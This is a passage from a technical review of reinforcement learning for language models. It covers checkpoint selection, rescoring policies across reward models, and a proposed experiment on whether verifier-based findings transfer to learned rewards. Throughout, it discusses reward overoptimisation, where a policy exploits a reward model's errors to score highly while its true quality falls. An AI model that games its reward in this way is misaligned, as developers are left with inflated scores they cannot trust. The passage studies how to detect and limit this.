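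Findings about run length are the clearest example of results that do not carry over. Khatri and colleagues' longest run with a verifier made 7,400 updates, and its pass rate was still rising slowly. One of Raychev and colleagues' policies, trained against a frozen judge, had lost more than a third of its peak rating by step 460. Even with a correct verifier, long runs have a drawback if developers plan to change the reward later. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths for 200 updates and classified the strategies in its solutions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which leaves fewer alternatives for the next reward model to reinforce. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question.

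### Choosing a checkpoint

With a correct verifier, developers can keep the checkpoint with the highest pass rate on held-out problems. *IsoCompute Playbook* uses a version of this rule, fitting only the points where a run reaches a new record. With a reward model, the highest-scoring checkpoint can be the one that best exploits the model's errors. In the example from Gao and colleagues' formula, if the learned score kept rising up to a distance of 9, developers following the rule would keep a policy with a true reward of about 1.1 instead of an earlier one with 1.79.

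Holding out prompts doesn't solve this, because the same reward model scores the responses to them. Lanchantin and colleagues chose their chat checkpoints by the training reward model's scores on 470 held-out prompts, adjusted for length. The adjustment corrects for length bias but not for the reward model's other biases. The choice of measure also mattered in Wilhelm and Kao's experiments, where final-answer accuracy was usually highest in the setting with the most updates, but a separate judge of the reasoning favoured a setting with fewer. Developers should therefore choose checkpoints by the measure they care about, or by an independent approximation of it.

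In the table, "tested" means someone has run the comparison with a learned reward, and "mechanism only" means the reasoning behind the setting still applies but the experiments above don't test it.

| Setting | Finding with a fixed verifier | With a frozen reward model | With a refreshed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aggregation | Little effect on the ceiling | Doubtful if scores depend on length | Doubtful for the same reason |
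| Clipping | Truncated ratios are stable over a wide range of limits | Mechanism only | Mechanism only |
| Advantage normalization | Three methods perform about equally | Doubtful, because near-ties become large advantages | Doubtful, though dividing by the group's deviation cancels changes of scale |
| Batch size | Slower learning and a higher ceiling | Mechanism only for the learning-rate rule; doubtful for the ceiling | The same, and short rounds may favour smaller batches |
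| Responses per prompt | The best number grows with the budget, then levels off | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Lag limit | About 8 steps | Tested for one update, with no measurable harm; mixed results for more | Mechanism only, if no old scores remain |
| KL strength | Often best at zero | Tested, and does not transfer | Doubtful |
| Run length | Gains continue for thousands of updates | Tested, and does not transfer | Doubtful; depends on how soon each reward model fails |
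| Checkpoint selection | Highest held-out pass rate | Tested, and fails once the policy overoptimises | Doubtful without an independent measure |

### How to compare rounds

Each round's final score comes from a different reward model, so these scores can't show whether the policy is improving. Rescoring all the policies with every reward model makes them comparable. In this invented example, each policy was trained against the reward model with the same number.

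| Policy | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Reward model 3 scores the first policy at 1.5 and the second at 2.1. This is useful evidence that the second round improved the policy, because neither policy trained against that model. The scores recorded during training, which were 2.0, 1.8 and 2.3 for the three rounds, suggest instead that the second round made the policy worse. The third policy did train against reward model 3, so its 2.3 may be inflated. Reward model 2 scores the second policy above the third, but the second policy trained against that model, so its score there may be inflated too. To compare the second and third policies, developers need human judgements or a fourth reward model trained before the policy trains again.

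Rescoring can't reveal errors that all the reward models share, so developers also need an evaluation that stays the same throughout the project. They can keep a set of prompts that they never use for training and have people compare each new policy's responses with those of one fixed earlier policy. Labellers' standards may change over several months, so each session should also repeat some old comparisons. With 400 independent comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 55% from 50%. Distinguishing 52% from 50% with the same confidence takes about 2,500 comparisons.

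Developers may also want to know what a new reward model will do before they train a policy against it, which is the subject of *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. The researchers train every reward model the same way, which is also useful for comparing rounds. If two reward models differ only in their data, and the policies start from the same weights and are trained the same way, developers can attribute a difference between the policies to the new labels.

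### An experiment that would settle more of the table

Researchers can use maths problems to test, without human labels, whether findings from verifiers carry over to reward models, because a correct checker can supply the reward model's training data and measure the true result. *DeepSeekMath* describes updating a reward model with such labels, but it doesn't compare lag limits or KL settings across rewards. An experiment could make that comparison using one policy, one GRPO recipe and one set of problems.

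| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Reward | The checker; a reward model trained once to imitate it; the same kind of reward model, retrained every 200 updates |
| Maximum lag | 0, 8 or 32 updates |
| KL penalty and reference | No penalty; a weak or strong penalty from the original model; a weak or strong penalty from a reference that moves every 200 updates |

The reward model should receive the problem and the response but never the reference answer, or it could become mostly a second checker. Researchers would train it on pairs of one correct and one wrong response from the starting policy. At each refresh, they would add 10,000 pairs from the current policy and retrain the model on all the data. These pairs become harder to find as the policy improves. With two responses per problem, half the problems give a usable pair at a 50% pass rate, but only 18% do at 90%. Collecting 10,000 pairs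 at the higher rate would take about 56,000 problems, or repeated attempts at fewer problems.

Several controls would make the results easier to interpret. After five rounds, the refreshed reward model has trained on 50,000 pairs, so a second frozen model should train on the same number of pairs from the starting policy. Another reward model should retrain on the original pairs with a new seed at every refresh, to measure the effect of replacing the model without adding new information. Researchers should rescale the learned scores to match the spread of the checker's scores on a saved set of responses, so that a given β is equally strong in every run. They should discard old scores at each refresh, then repeat the runs with old scores kept and a lag of 32, which would leave old scores in up to 32 of every 200 batches, or 16%.

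The factors give 45 combinations, or 135 runs with three seeds per combination. At 1,000 updates per run and the speed of Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter runs, this would take about 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the controls and reward models. That is half of what their sweep used. A smaller policy would need much less compute. A pilot should first confirm that a policy trained without a penalty overoptimises against the frozen reward model, because otherwise the experiment can't show what refreshing corrects.

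The checker would measure the pass rate on held-out problems every 50 updates in every run. The main question is whether a setting has the same effect under each reward. If raising the lag from 0 to 32 lowered the pass rate by 2 points with the checker and by 9 with the refreshed reward model, the 7-point difference would show that the checker result doesn't transfer. With a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the standard error of this difference would be about 2.3 points for one KL setting and about 1 point when averaged over all five.

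If a setting had the same effect with the verifier and the retrained reward model but a different effect with the frozen one, retraining would be enough to make advice from verifier experiments usable. If its effect with the retrained model differed from both others, developers would have to tune the setting for their own retraining schedule. Unlike human labels, the verifier's labels contain no mistakes. Repeating a few of the runs with a quarter of the labels reversed at random would show how well the conclusions hold under that much noise, but not how they would change if labellers shared a bias.
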